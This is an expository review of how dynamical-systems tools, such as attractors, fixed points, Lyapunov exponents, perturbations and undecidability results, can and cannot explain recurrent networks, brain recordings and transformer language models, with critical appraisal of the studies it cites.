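In the simulations so far, the recorded neurons reflected every variable of the true system, but real recordings cover only a small part of a brain. William Qian and colleagues found in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024) that recording only some of a circuit's neurons can give the fitted model an attractor that the real circuit lacks.

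A small example shows how a missing neuron can mislead us. Suppose a recorded unit $y$ simply follows an unrecorded unit $h$:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + h.$$

On each trial, a signal from elsewhere holds $h$ at either +1 or −1, and $y$ moves from near zero towards the same value. Someone who fits a model with $y$ as its only state variable might find

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + \text{sign}(y).$$

This equation fits every trial exactly, as long as $y$ already has the right sign when the recording starts. It has attractors at +1 and −1, so the unit looks like a one-bit memory, but the real unit stores nothing. If the outside signal stops and $h$ returns to zero, so does $y$.

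An injective readout wouldn't prevent this mistake. The wrong model has one state variable, which is fully visible in the recording. The correct model has two, and the recording doesn't show $h$ directly, so requiring an injective readout would rule out the correct model. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that their model can't yet account for inputs from areas outside the recording. Requiring every state variable to be visible protects against invented variables, but only if the researcher has recorded enough neurons to show the real ones.

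### Thousands of networks with the same fixed points

A researcher can see every unit and weight in a network trained on a task, but still needs to know how far that network represents others trained on the same task. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, making 2,880 networks for each task.

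The tasks were the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy streams while ignoring the other. The researchers first measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks given the same inputs. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network of the same type were more alike than two trained networks of different types. Such a score may therefore depend more on the architecture than on the computation.

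The fixed points were much more consistent. For the three-bit memory, the researchers drew each network's fixed points as nodes in a graph. They nudged the state away from each point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The graphs were very similar across architectures, with eight stable points and saddles that lead to them. On the sine-wave task, each requested frequency produced a single fixed point in the middle of a loop, and the eigenvalues at that point gave roughly the requested frequency.

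The comparison of graphs slightly overstates the agreement, because the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. The result still supports fixed-point analysis on these tasks, since two analysts who each picked a network at random would probably draw similar phase portraits.

### One task, several mechanisms

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with other tasks. They first trained 10,000 networks of only two units on a task where the state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. They found several kinds of dynamics. Some networks have a stable fixed point near the target, others have a cycle that passes near it, and in others the state passes through the target and then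 decays to zero.

A linear network that has to reach (0, 1) in two steps can solve the task in the same three ways. One solution rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step. Two others multiply it by the matrices

$$W_{\text{stay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{decay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Step | Rotation | $W_{\text{stay}}$ | $W_{\text{decay}}$ |
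|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.25) |

All three networks have zero error because the task only checks the state at step 2. If the task also required the state to be (0, 1) at step 3, $W_{\text{stay}}$ would be the only two-by-two matrix that solves it.

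Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain recurrent networks on each of three larger tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", 20 to 50 time steps apart, and has to produce an output pulse the same interval after Set. One network uses a single path through the state space for both intervals. The Ready pulse starts the state moving along this path towards the output, and the Set pulse moves it back to an earlier point. If the Set pulse comes too late, the network produces its output without it. Another network uses separate regions of the state space for the two intervals, and its state circles in a closed loop until the Set pulse arrives. Both networks perform well on the intervals used in training.

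Longer intervals therefore reveal differences that do not appear in the training task. The same happened in a task where networks compared the heights of two pulses. One network stored the first height as a position among slow points, while another stored it as one of several cycles. The cycles affected the output only when the researchers used larger pulses and longer delays than in training.

The variety was limited, however, since when the researchers reduced each network's dynamics to a small graph, four graphs covered 93% of the networks trained on the Ready-Set task. An analyst could realistically describe all the common solutions, but would have to study many networks to find them. Changing the architecture also changed which solutions appeared. The most common type among GRU networks never occurred in the 400 plain networks. *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a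 function of network size* (Jarne and Laje, 2019) also reports that small networks can solve the same task with different dynamics.

Turner and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues because the earlier tasks required an informative output at every moment, while their own required one only at the end of a trial. The two-step example supports this, since one extra check removed all the alternatives. When Turner and colleagues tested one of the earlier tasks, adding up a selected stream, they found only quantitative differences between networks.

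But a continuous output doesn't always lead to a single mechanism. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms. Training scored the output over almost all of each interval, yet the networks switched in several ways. Sometimes a different group of units became active, sometimes a shift in average activity moved the network near a different unstable fixed point, and sometimes the units changed their relative timing so that their contributions cancelled or added up. The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs. The score depended only on the frequency band of the network's average activity, which leaves much more freedom than an exact target at every step.

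### Solutions that training rarely finds

Different internal dynamics can produce the same trained behaviour, which researchers call solution degeneracy. Ann Huang and colleagues proposed ways to measure and control it in 2025. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, cite that work among studies in which changing the random start, the scale of the initial weights or the architecture was sometimes enough to produce different solutions. They argue that on many tasks these changes aren't enough, because training strongly favours simple arrangements of fixed points and cycles. Networks may therefore have similar dynamics because of how people train them, even when the task allows other solutions.

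To test this, they trained one network normally and a second one with an added penalty. The penalty was high if a linear function of the second network's activity could predict the activity of the first. They left out the part of the activity that drives the output, since this has to be similar if both networks solve the task. The direction of prediction matters because if the penalty had instead measured how well the first network's activity predicts the second's, the second network could have kept the usual solution and lowered its penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

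On the three-bit memory task, the normally trained network had the familiar stable points at the corners of a cube. The first alternative network had no fixed points that stabilised any of the eight outputs, and its activity oscillated while it stored the bits. The second alternative, which the researchers also penalised for resembling the first, had fixed points at the corners, but they were unstable. To remember an angle, the normally trained networks used a ring of fixed points. One of the alternatives stored the angle in rotating activity, so the direction that encoded it kept changing.

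The alternatives usually performed somewhat worse than the standard networks under the training conditions, and on the three-bit memory their outputs had small but visible errors. But the rotating network remembered angles significantly better than the standard ones when the noise was strong and the delay long, and worse when the delay was short. These differences suggest that the alternatives work differently from the standard networks.

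Qian and Pehlevan trained only two alternatives per task in this way, so their results don't show how common such solutions are. But they do show that a network can perform these tasks reasonably well without a stable fixed point for every memory. If we find that a trained network stores three bits at eight attractors, we have learned how that network works, but we can't conclude that a brain performing the same task must have eight attractors too, even if thousands of other trained networks do.

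The preference for simple solutions makes trained networks easier to understand, but it also makes them a biased sample of the possible mechanisms. According to Qian and Pehlevan, a 2025 study by Pagan and colleagues found that a large population of trained networks covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

### Pushing the state and watching what happens

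One brief push would expose the false memory in the unit $y$, even though the fitted equation and the real unit behave the same way on every normal trial. Suppose $h$ is +1, the unit rests at +1, and an experimenter briefly pushes it to −0.5. The fitted equation predicts that the unit will go on to −1 and stay there, but the real unit returns to +1.

Deleting the modifier directions and silencing the kick neurons were both tests of this kind in trained networks. Such tests are especially important when someone explains a large network by fitting a smaller one to it, as Langdon and Engel do with their latent circuits (2025), because the small circuit may reproduce the large network's activity through a different mechanism. A convincing test is to use the small circuit to predict how a specific change to the large network's connections will alter the large network's behaviour, and then make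 the change.

Experiments on living brains are less precise but can still be informative. Sedler and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used light to perturb neurons and found that fixed points helped predict how the circuit would respond.

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying neural dynamics using nonlinear interventional state space models*, worked out what perturbations can establish mathematically. Their model has a hidden state $x$ that follows

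$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $g$ is the unknown rule, $u_t$ is the stimulation, $B$ determines which state variables it reaches, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for stimulated variables and 1 for the rest, so stimulation replaces a variable's normal update instead of adding to it. The researchers call this a hard intervention.

Their first theorem concerns recordings without stimulation. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian and affects the whole state, that different states produce different activity, and that the rule is smooth. If these assumptions hold, the recordings determine the dynamics up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift. Such a change preserves the number and stability of the fixed points, so unlimited data would be enough to distinguish one attractor from two. The example with $y$ and $h$ violates the second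 assumption, because states with the same $y$ but different $h$ produce the same recorded activity.

Without stimulation, however, the data can't determine which coordinates are the natural ones. In the SIR model of epidemics, the data would support $S$ and $I$ no better than their sum and difference. An intervention distinguishes the two pairs. If someone fixes $I$ and lets $S$ evolve, the sum and difference both change, so this is an intervention on a single variable only in the original coordinates. Tolle and colleagues proved that interventions identify the individual variables, apart from their order, scale and zero point, if for every pair some intervention affects one and not the other. This also helps determine what a model's variables correspond to, although it doesn't supply their names.

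Interventions also help in practice because they push the system into states it would rarely visit otherwise. The researchers simulated three theories of decision-making, in which evidence decays towards a single resting state, accumulates along a line attractor, or pushes the state into one of two stable wells. These systems can produce trajectories that look the same. With random interventions, the best of ten training runs recovered the correct type of motion for each system. A linear version of the model merged the two wells into one even with the same interventions, so interventions can't compensate for a model that can't represent the true dynamics.

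They then varied the number of interventions in the training data for the two-well system from none to about 600. Recovery of the hidden state rose from near chance to nearly perfect. Some of that gain may come from finding the right coordinates, since a rotated state is scored as an error. Varying the pulses' strength helped more than varying their timing. Identical pulses at regular intervals worked worst, and typical experiments use something close to that design.

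Throughout these tests, even the models that failed to recover the hidden state reconstructed the observed activity almost perfectly. Rollout accuracy, which measures how well a model predicts the whole trial from the starting state alone, was a better guide and tracked the true recovery closely. Researchers can also calculate it for real recordings, which they can't do with state $R^2$.

Tolle and colleagues applied the method to 1,371 trials from a macaque's prefrontal cortex, about half of them with electrical stimulation at one of 12 sites. The nonlinear model reconstructed both kinds of trial better than a linear one, but its rollouts were clearly better only on trials with stimulation. In recordings from one epilepsy patient, both models were tested on a stimulation site left out of training. The nonlinear model's rollout accuracy was 0.71 and the linear model's was 0.37, but the site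 was only 3.5 mm from one used in training.

These results show that a nonlinear model predicts the responses better than a linear one, but they don't confirm the nonlinear model's fixed points. The theorem also assumes that stimulation completely overrides the normal update of the variables it reaches, but an electrode may only add to their activity. In simulations, recovery was partly robust to weaker interventions of this kind. Silencing neurons with light may come closer to what the theorem requires.

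## Can the equations be known and the behaviour still be out of reach?

Even when researchers have recovered the right equations, or wrote them in the first place, they may be unable to say what the system will do. This is a problem for the sense of interpretability that promises prediction or guarantees. The Lorenz system has only three short equations, but at the usual parameter values its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time. A small error in the starting state therefore grows on average like $e^{0.9t}$, and an error of one millionth reaches a size of about 1 after

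$$t = \frac{\ln 10^6}{0.9} \approx 15$$

units of time, or roughly 20 turns around the attractor's lobes. Measuring the start a million times more precisely would extend the forecast only to about 31 units.

Solving the equations exactly would not stop small errors from growing. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) illustrates this growth with the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$. Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to 0.530 and 0.996 after ten steps. The map has an exact solution, $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$, but the factor $2^n$ doubles any error in the angle at every step. Stein and Raidl also caution that a Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time for infinitely small errors. A real error may grow faster or slower for a while, so the 15 units are typical but not guaranteed.

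Someone who runs an artificial network knows its exact starting state and can simulate it. Rounding still limits prediction, since two computers that round the Lorenz calculation differently in the sixteenth digit would disagree completely after about 40 time units. A simulation also doesn't make the outcome easier to understand. Stein and Raidl use a stricter standard, "pragmatic understanding", which a person has if they can foresee a model's main consequences without exact calculation and can steer its behaviour. Chaos makes this hard even with full access to the model, because an explanation of one run may not apply to another with almost the same input.

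### Twenty oscillators near the edge of chaos

People often choose networks of masses and springs because they expect them to be interpretable. Each state variable is a position or a velocity, and the equations follow Newton's laws. In *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, Munigety (2026) trained networks of 20 mass-spring oscillators by adjusting their masses, stiffnesses and damping (the friction that drains energy). The paper is a single preprint by an independent researcher, so its numerical results need confirmation.

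He first varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.6 and measured the largest Lyapunov exponent under a weak input. The exponent fell steadily from +0.23 to −0.028, crossing zero at a damping of about 0.121. At the lowest damping, an error doubles about every 3 units of time, and at the highest it halves about every 25. He then trained networks to recall a bit they had received between 1 and 16 steps earlier. Their average damping settled between 0.07 and 0.23, around the boundary between chaotic and stable motion.

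In Munigety's account, the variables in such a network keep their physical names, and researchers can monitor its energy and plot the phase space in which it computes. But nobody can tell from the equations why a given input produces a given output, any more than they can for other chaotic systems. He calls the benefit "a real but bounded gain".

He argued for this distinction but did not test it, for example by asking whether anyone could explain the networks' answers. He also reported no exponents for the trained networks, in which training had changed the masses and stiffnesses as well as the damping. The untrained networks he used for comparison had a damping of 0.077, so training may not have changed the damping much. If the trained networks do lie near the boundary, errors in them grow slowly. With an exponent of 0.02, an error takes about 115 units of time to grow tenfold. The claim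 about plotting is also generous, because the state of 20 oscillators is 40 numbers.

Without input, friction can only lower the energy, which guarantees that the network eventually stops moving, however erratic its path. The positive exponents don't contradict this, because they describe networks that receive input, over runs of 500 steps.

### When the start is known exactly

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes systems with only two or three variables whose long-term behaviour no general method can predict, even when the starting state is known exactly. Physicists are finding similar limits in a growing number of physical systems, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

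Ordinary chaos is simpler than the behaviour of Moore's systems. Moore writes the state of a standard chaotic map as an endless string of 0s and 1s with a point in the middle, and each step shifts the string one place past the point. The digit next to the point after 1,000 steps is therefore the one 1,000 places along the original string. In Moore's systems, each step first replaces a few digits near the point and then shifts the string left or right, depending on what those digits were. One of his rules turns …0001.1000… into …0000.1100… and then shifts it left. This restores the original string, which is therefore a fixed point.

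These operations are enough to imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing proved that no general algorithm can determine whether such a machine will ever halt. In Moore's systems, halting corresponds to the state entering a particular region, so no general algorithm can determine which starting states ever get there. It is also undecidable whether a given state lies on a cycle or whether the system is chaotic. One can always run a simulation, but a state that hasn't reached the region after a million steps may still reach it later.

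The proof rules out a method that works for every case, but particular cases may still be easy. It also doesn't show that such systems are common. Moore calls his examples "somewhat contrived", although he thinks it plausible that the motion of three bodies under gravity is similarly complex. His systems need unlimited precision, because the digits far from the point hold the contents of the tape.

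Parker (2003), in *Undecidability in Rn*, complained that some claims of undecidability in physics don't specify what it means to decide a question about real numbers. One of his examples is a system with riddled basins, in which starting states that lead to one attractor have others arbitrarily close to them that lead elsewhere. Such basins are undecidable by the definition he proposes, but they are often approximable by an older, weaker standard, meaning an algorithm can classify all but an arbitrarily small share of starting states correctly.

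### A thousand units that can run any program

Recurrent neural networks have the same limit as Moore's systems. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) studied networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous activities and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. They proved that such networks can simulate any Turing machine, and that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

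The network stores a string of bits in the activity of a single unit. It writes the activity in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become

$$q = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{55}{64}.$$

To read the first bit, the network computes $4q - 2$, which is about 1.44 here, and clips it to 1. To remove that bit, it computes $4q - 3 = 7/16$, which encodes the remaining bits, 0 and 1. Two such stores, one for each side of the machine's current position, can hold the whole tape.

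No general method can therefore determine whether such a network, started from a given state, will ever reach an equilibrium. This limits what one can learn from solving a piecewise-linear network region by region. Clipping $z$ to between 0 and 1 equals $\max(0, z) - \max(0, z-1)$, so a network with twice as many ReLU units can reproduce Siegelmann and Sontag's network exactly. One could in principle find all the ReLU network's fixed points and still have no general method for determining whether a given starting state reaches one of them.

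The result depends on activities with unlimited precision, and a little noise would break the construction. An error of one millionth in $q$ makes everything after about the tenth bit unreadable, because removing each bit multiplies the error by four. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that the question becomes decidable if units can only be on or off, since the network then has finitely many states. It is also decidable for any network run at fixed precision on a real computer, because the network must eventually repeat a state. This is little help in practice, since 1,058 units with 32 bits each have $2^{33{,}856}$ possible states.

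### Easy to check, hard to count

Hopfield networks with symmetric weights avoid undecidability because they have finitely many states, and energy descent guarantees that they settle. But their behaviour may still be infeasible to compute. In *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets*, Floréen and Orponen (1989) asked how hard it is to assess a network when all its weights are known.

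Checking that a known pattern is stable is easy, but counting the other stable states is much harder. This can be shown with networks whose stable states encode the ways to divide a list of positive whole numbers into two groups of equal size and equal total. For a list of $k$ numbers, the network has $k + 2$ units. It always has two stable states, and has more only if such a division exists. In this version, a unit whose inputs sum to zero takes the value +1.

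The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a solution, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, and the corresponding six-unit network has four stable states. If we replace the 4 with an 8, there is no solution and the network has only two stable states. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 numbers from 100. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. Counting all the stable states is at least as hard.

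Basins are no easier to analyse, since Floréen and Orponen proved that computing the size of a stable state's basin is NP-hard, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. In *Attraction Radii in Binary Hopfield Nets Are Hard to Compute* (1993), they showed that the attraction radius is also NP-hard to compute, and hard even to approximate. This radius is the largest number of wrong units that the network is certain to correct, which is the guarantee a user of the memory would most like to have. Only the radius for correction in a single step is easy to compute.

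These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. They don't show that a typical Hopfield memory is hard to analyse, and approximate answers often take little computation. If we start a network from 1,000 random states and count how many end at a particular attractor, we can usually estimate its basin's share of all states to within about three percentage points. However, sampling can miss a very small basin and can't prove that none exists.

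### Limits that other models share

None of this is a good reason to prefer deep networks. The halting problem applies to every general-purpose programming language, yet programmers still understand many programs and prove some correct. A feed-forward network always halts after its last layer, but it can raise the same kind of counting and search problems. Floréen and Orponen proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether any pattern makes all the units of a network take the value +1 after one parallel update. Such an update is the same calculation as one layer of a feed-forward network with on-off units.

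Training an ordinary deep network is also a dynamical process, with the weights as the state. Stein and Raidl argue that training is hard to understand for some of the same reasons that complex natural systems are. They cite experiments in which one parameter of the distribution of starting weights determined whether training converged. Researchers have the exact update rule, the data and the code, but can rarely foresee such effects.

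For ordinary chaotic systems, we can often know the long-run statistics even when we can't predict single trajectories. *Generative learning for nonlinear dynamics* (Gilpin, 2023) describes two tools for this. The natural measure of an attractor gives the share of time the system spends in each part of it. For the logistic map above, we can calculate this measure exactly, and trajectories from almost every starting value spend about 20% of their time below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. Pesin's formula equates the rate at which a system produces new information with the sum of its positive Lyapunov exponents. For the Lorenz system, this rate is about 1.3 bits per unit of time, so a forecast over 15 units uses up about 20 bits of precision in the starting state, or a factor of about a million.

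Statistics are enough for a model that reconstructs the long-term behaviour of a chaotic system, but they are of little use to someone who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer to a particular input. Moore found that in his systems even statistics such as Lyapunov exponents, which are long-run averages, are impossible to compute.

### Guarantees that cost memory

A designer can avoid chaos by making the model contracting. This means that any two states that receive the same input move closer together at every step:

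$$\lVert F(x,u) - F(y,u) \rVert \le c\,\lVert x - y \rVert, \qquad c < 1.$$

With a constant input, a contracting model has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state converges to it. If noise shifts the state by at most $d$ per step, it can never move the state further than $d/(1-c)$ from its undisturbed path. With $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$, that limit is 0.1.

Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester developed recurrent equilibrium networks, which are contracting for every setting of their trainable parameters. Training therefore can't break this property, and nobody has to understand the individual weights to rely on it.

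A contracting model, however, can't store anything permanently. The one-unit memory keeps its bit because states on opposite sides of zero move apart, which can't happen in a contracting model. If we reduce its feedback strength from 2 to 0.5, the stepwise version with $\delta = 0.1$ becomes contracting with $c = 0.95$. After 100 steps, less than 1% of the difference between two starting states remains. No contracting model can have the eight attractors of the three-bit memory.

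Munigety found a related trade-off in his oscillators. More damping makes them more stable but shortens the period over which training can detect an input's effect. If the smallest detectable effect is 5% of the original, his formula gives a period of about 49 at a damping of 0.121, but only 10 at 0.6. In practice, the trained networks lost their advantage over untrained ones at a delay of about 11 steps. He thinks this is because learning needs a much stronger signal than detection does. The 11-step figure is uncertain because he trained only three networks for each delay, and the trained ones were slightly ahead again at 16 steps.

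Many tasks don't need permanent memory. A contracting model with $c = 0.999$ could hold a word's effect as long as the sentiment network's slowest memory does, but its bound on the effect of noise would be $1{,}000d$, a hundred times weaker than with $c = 0.9$.

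## Do the same methods explain transformers and other large networks?

Large language models have no such guarantees. Most are transformers, which have separate weights in every layer, and nobody chose their fixed points in advance. But researchers have begun to study them with dynamical-systems tools. If researchers can explain a transformer with these tools as well as they can explain a small recurrent network, the advantage in interpretability comes from the method of analysis, not the class of model.

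### Three kinds of step

A language model computes step by step in at least three ways. Within one pass, the layers update each token's state in order. Researchers call this state the residual stream because each layer adds its output to it. The model then produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again. A program can also repeatedly feed whole replies back to the model as new prompts.

| Step | State | Same rule at every step? | What "attractor" can mean |
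|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | a vector for each token | not in an ordinary transformer | a path that nearby states approach over several layers |
| One token | stored results for all the text so far | yes | a pattern of activity or text that keeps returning |
| One reply | the text that the program keeps | yes, but with random sampling | a type of text that the loop seldom leaves |

The usual definition of an attractor concerns what happens when a system runs indefinitely. A transformer with 32 layers stops after 32 steps, and each step follows a different rule, but it can still correct errors. Suppose each layer moves a one-number state halfway towards that layer's own target $c_l$:

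$$x_{l+1} = x_l + 0.5\,(c_l - x_l).$$

Suppose each layer of a network moves every state halfway to that layer's target. Two states that start 1 apart are then less than 0.001 apart after ten layers. If the targets differ between layers, the network corrects errors without having a fixed point. But such a network would be useless, because its output would hardly depend on its input. A transformer that removed every disturbance to its tokens' states would give the same answer to every prompt. A useful transformer can at most correct disturbances in directions that don't distinguish one prompt from another.

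### From layer to layer

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for self-correction of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 32 layers. They ran it on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the last token's state twice per layer, which gave 64 snapshots of 4,096 numbers each. Most of these numbers were strongly correlated from one snapshot to the next, and the state moved further per step in the later layers. Some correlation is to be expected, because each layer adds an update to the old state, much like an Euler step. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless found the correlation surprising, because nothing in the design gives an individual number a fixed meaning.

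They also plotted each number against its rate of change across layers, and likened the resulting loops to unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that nearby trajectories leave. The plots averaged 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero for layers in shuffled order. This is weak evidence for such orbits, because almost any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, and a true periodic orbit also requires a rule that repeats.

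Their perturbation test is more informative. They reduced the states to two principal components, the two directions in which the states vary most, and laid a grid of points over the resulting plane. They then converted each point back into a full state, put it into the network in place of the original, and followed its path. States inserted at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned fairly close to the normal path. Many of those inserted at layer 0 ended far from it. The results were even worse at layer 31, although those states had few steps left in which to recover. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which doesn't fit these results well.

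The test used a single short prompt. Each inserted state kept only two dimensions of variation, so it lost most of what was specific to that prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts compared paths in the plane but did not compare the words the model then predicted. A state could return to the normal path without leading to the right word.

The cause of the recovery is also unclear. If the other tokens' states are intact, attention can bring information from them back into the last token. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists solved a similar problem in mice. Activity in a motor area recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, but did not recover before the end of the delay when they silenced it in both. This suggests that each hemisphere can restore the other. The equivalent test in a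 transformer would disturb the other tokens' states as well as the last token's.

### From token to token

As a transformer generates text, it stores keys and values for every token in its context. Until the context is full, its state grows with each token, so no state can equal the next one and the transformer has no fixed points in the strict sense.

In very small transformers, a dynamical description can still explain a good deal. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, trained single-layer transformers to predict physical systems. An undamped oscillation follows the rule

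$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1},$$

where $\omega$ is the angle it covers per step. For a slow oscillation, this rule gives the latest value a positive weight and the one before it a negative weight. The softmax in attention produces only positive weights that add up to 1, so a single attention head without other components can't follow the rule and smooths the oscillation out. Attention is more useful when the recording leaves out some variables. It can then combine several past observations to make up for what is missing, much as two positions of a pendulum reveal its speed.

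Larger models have mostly received statistical descriptions. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2-medium, an early language model with 345 million parameters. They tracked 128 of its internal numbers while it wrote 256 tokens. One measure captured how long fluctuations stay correlated, and another how much the synchrony between the numbers varies. They combined the two into an index and calculated it for 15 runs in each of five conditions:

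| Condition | Mean index |
|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.41 |
| The same prompts, with noise added to some weights | 0.19 |
| The same prompts, with some attention heads removed | 0.17 |
| The same prompts, with very random sampling | −0.19 |
| Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | −0.58 |

Ugail and Howard conclude that the index reliably distinguishes these regimes, but after they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the very random sampling differed significantly from normal reasoning. The published figures are also inconsistent. Going by the standard errors in their table, reasoning and repetition differ by nearly eight standard errors, but the reported $t$ statistic is only 2.48.

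Even a reliable index would explain little. The index is high when correlations resemble those typical of an awake human brain, which have no known significance for a transformer. The conditions also produced very different texts, so the index may just reflect how random or repetitive the output was, as Ugail and Howard partly acknowledge. They didn't look for attractors, and their index doesn't describe how the model produces any particular word.

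### From reply to reply

When a program feeds a model's replies back to it, the state is a piece of text. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why the standard stability theorems don't apply to such loops. Researchers turn the text into vectors, called embeddings, only to measure it. The theorems also assume properties such as smoothness, which nobody can verify for a rule that turns one text into another.

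If the program samples randomly from all possible tokens, every reply has a nonzero probability in every round, so the loop can eventually leave any region. A "basin" is then only a region the loop rarely leaves.

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how easily such loops change course. He ran OpenAI's small commercial model gpt-4o-mini in loops of 30 rounds and clustered the embedded texts, treating each cluster as a basin. In some runs he inserted extra text partway through, then compared the final cluster with that of an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

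Even two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. In loops that add each reply to a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens of well-chosen text was enough to raise this rate to 50%. The rate levelled off near 67%, about 32 percentage points above the rate for undisturbed runs.

How often insertions caused lasting changes depended on how much of the conversation the program kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved about 36% of runs out of their original cluster, and they were still outside it at the end. When it kept the whole history, inserting 1,500 tokens did this in 75% to 80% of runs. In loops where each reply replaces the previous text, the inserted text itself became the next state, so nearly every insertion seemed to succeed. When the program showed the model the text without storing it as the next state, 12% to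 32% of runs switched.

The basins in these experiments are therefore properties of the model, program and sampling method together. They provide little information about the model's internal computation, and they also depend on how long the loops run. One apparent difference in how well loops stayed in their new basins shrank by 73% when Kaplanski ran them for another 50 rounds. The results come from a single-author preprint, with a partial replication on a second OpenAI model.

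### Transformers that reuse their layers

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Because it repeats the same computation, as a recurrent network does, it can have fixed points in the usual sense, which are states that the block leaves unchanged.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested four such models on 256 mathematics questions. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how quickly its states approached the final ones. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to looping settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the three models that settled, the state still changed from layer to layer within each loop. With a block of four layers, for example, it moves through the same four points in every loop.

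One reason for the difference is that the three stable models feed the original prompt into the block again at every loop. A simplified version with a one-number state is

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + e,$$

where $e$ is the prompt's contribution. If $\rho$ is 0.25, the state converges to about $1.33e$ from any start, so the resting state depends on the prompt alone. If $\rho$ is 1, the state grows by $e$ in every loop and never settles.

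Blayney and colleagues made almost exactly this change in a version of Parcae with 140 million parameters. They replaced the matrix that carries the state from one loop to the next with a single number $\rho$, and trained the model with at most 16 loops. When they ran it for more loops than in training, the model with $\rho = 0.25$ predicted about as well as before, but with $\rho = 1$ the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. This is good evidence that stability matters in a language model, because the researchers controlled stability directly.

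It doesn't explain what the model computes on the way to its fixed point. To study this, Blayney and colleagues used methods from work on ordinary transformers, such as measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention and decoding the intermediate states. Each loop usually repeated the same sequence of stages that a comparable ordinary transformer goes through once. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a review of work on these models, reports mixed evidence that the loops carry out a hidden chain of reasoning, one step per loop, as some people hope.

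A fixed point may not reveal which algorithm a network used to reach it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained small looped transformers on tasks that require an answer at every position of a list. In the simplest task, the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so the list 1, 0, 1, 1 should give 1, 1, 0, 1. One network might compute all four answers in the first loop, and another might compute one more in each loop. Once both have finished, further loops change nothing, so skipping a late loop or comparing the Jacobians of successive late loops will give the same result for both networks.

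This happened to Zhang and colleagues, who trained 64 networks whose accuracy on longer lists ranged from 0 to 100%. They could run the test on 50 of them, and skipping one loop never made a solved example wrong. So they recorded when each answer reached its final value. On harder tasks, where the networks had to combine a list of permutations, the correct answers spread along the list at a constant speed. They advanced one item per loop in networks trained with as many loops as list items, and two items per loop in networks trained with half as many loops.

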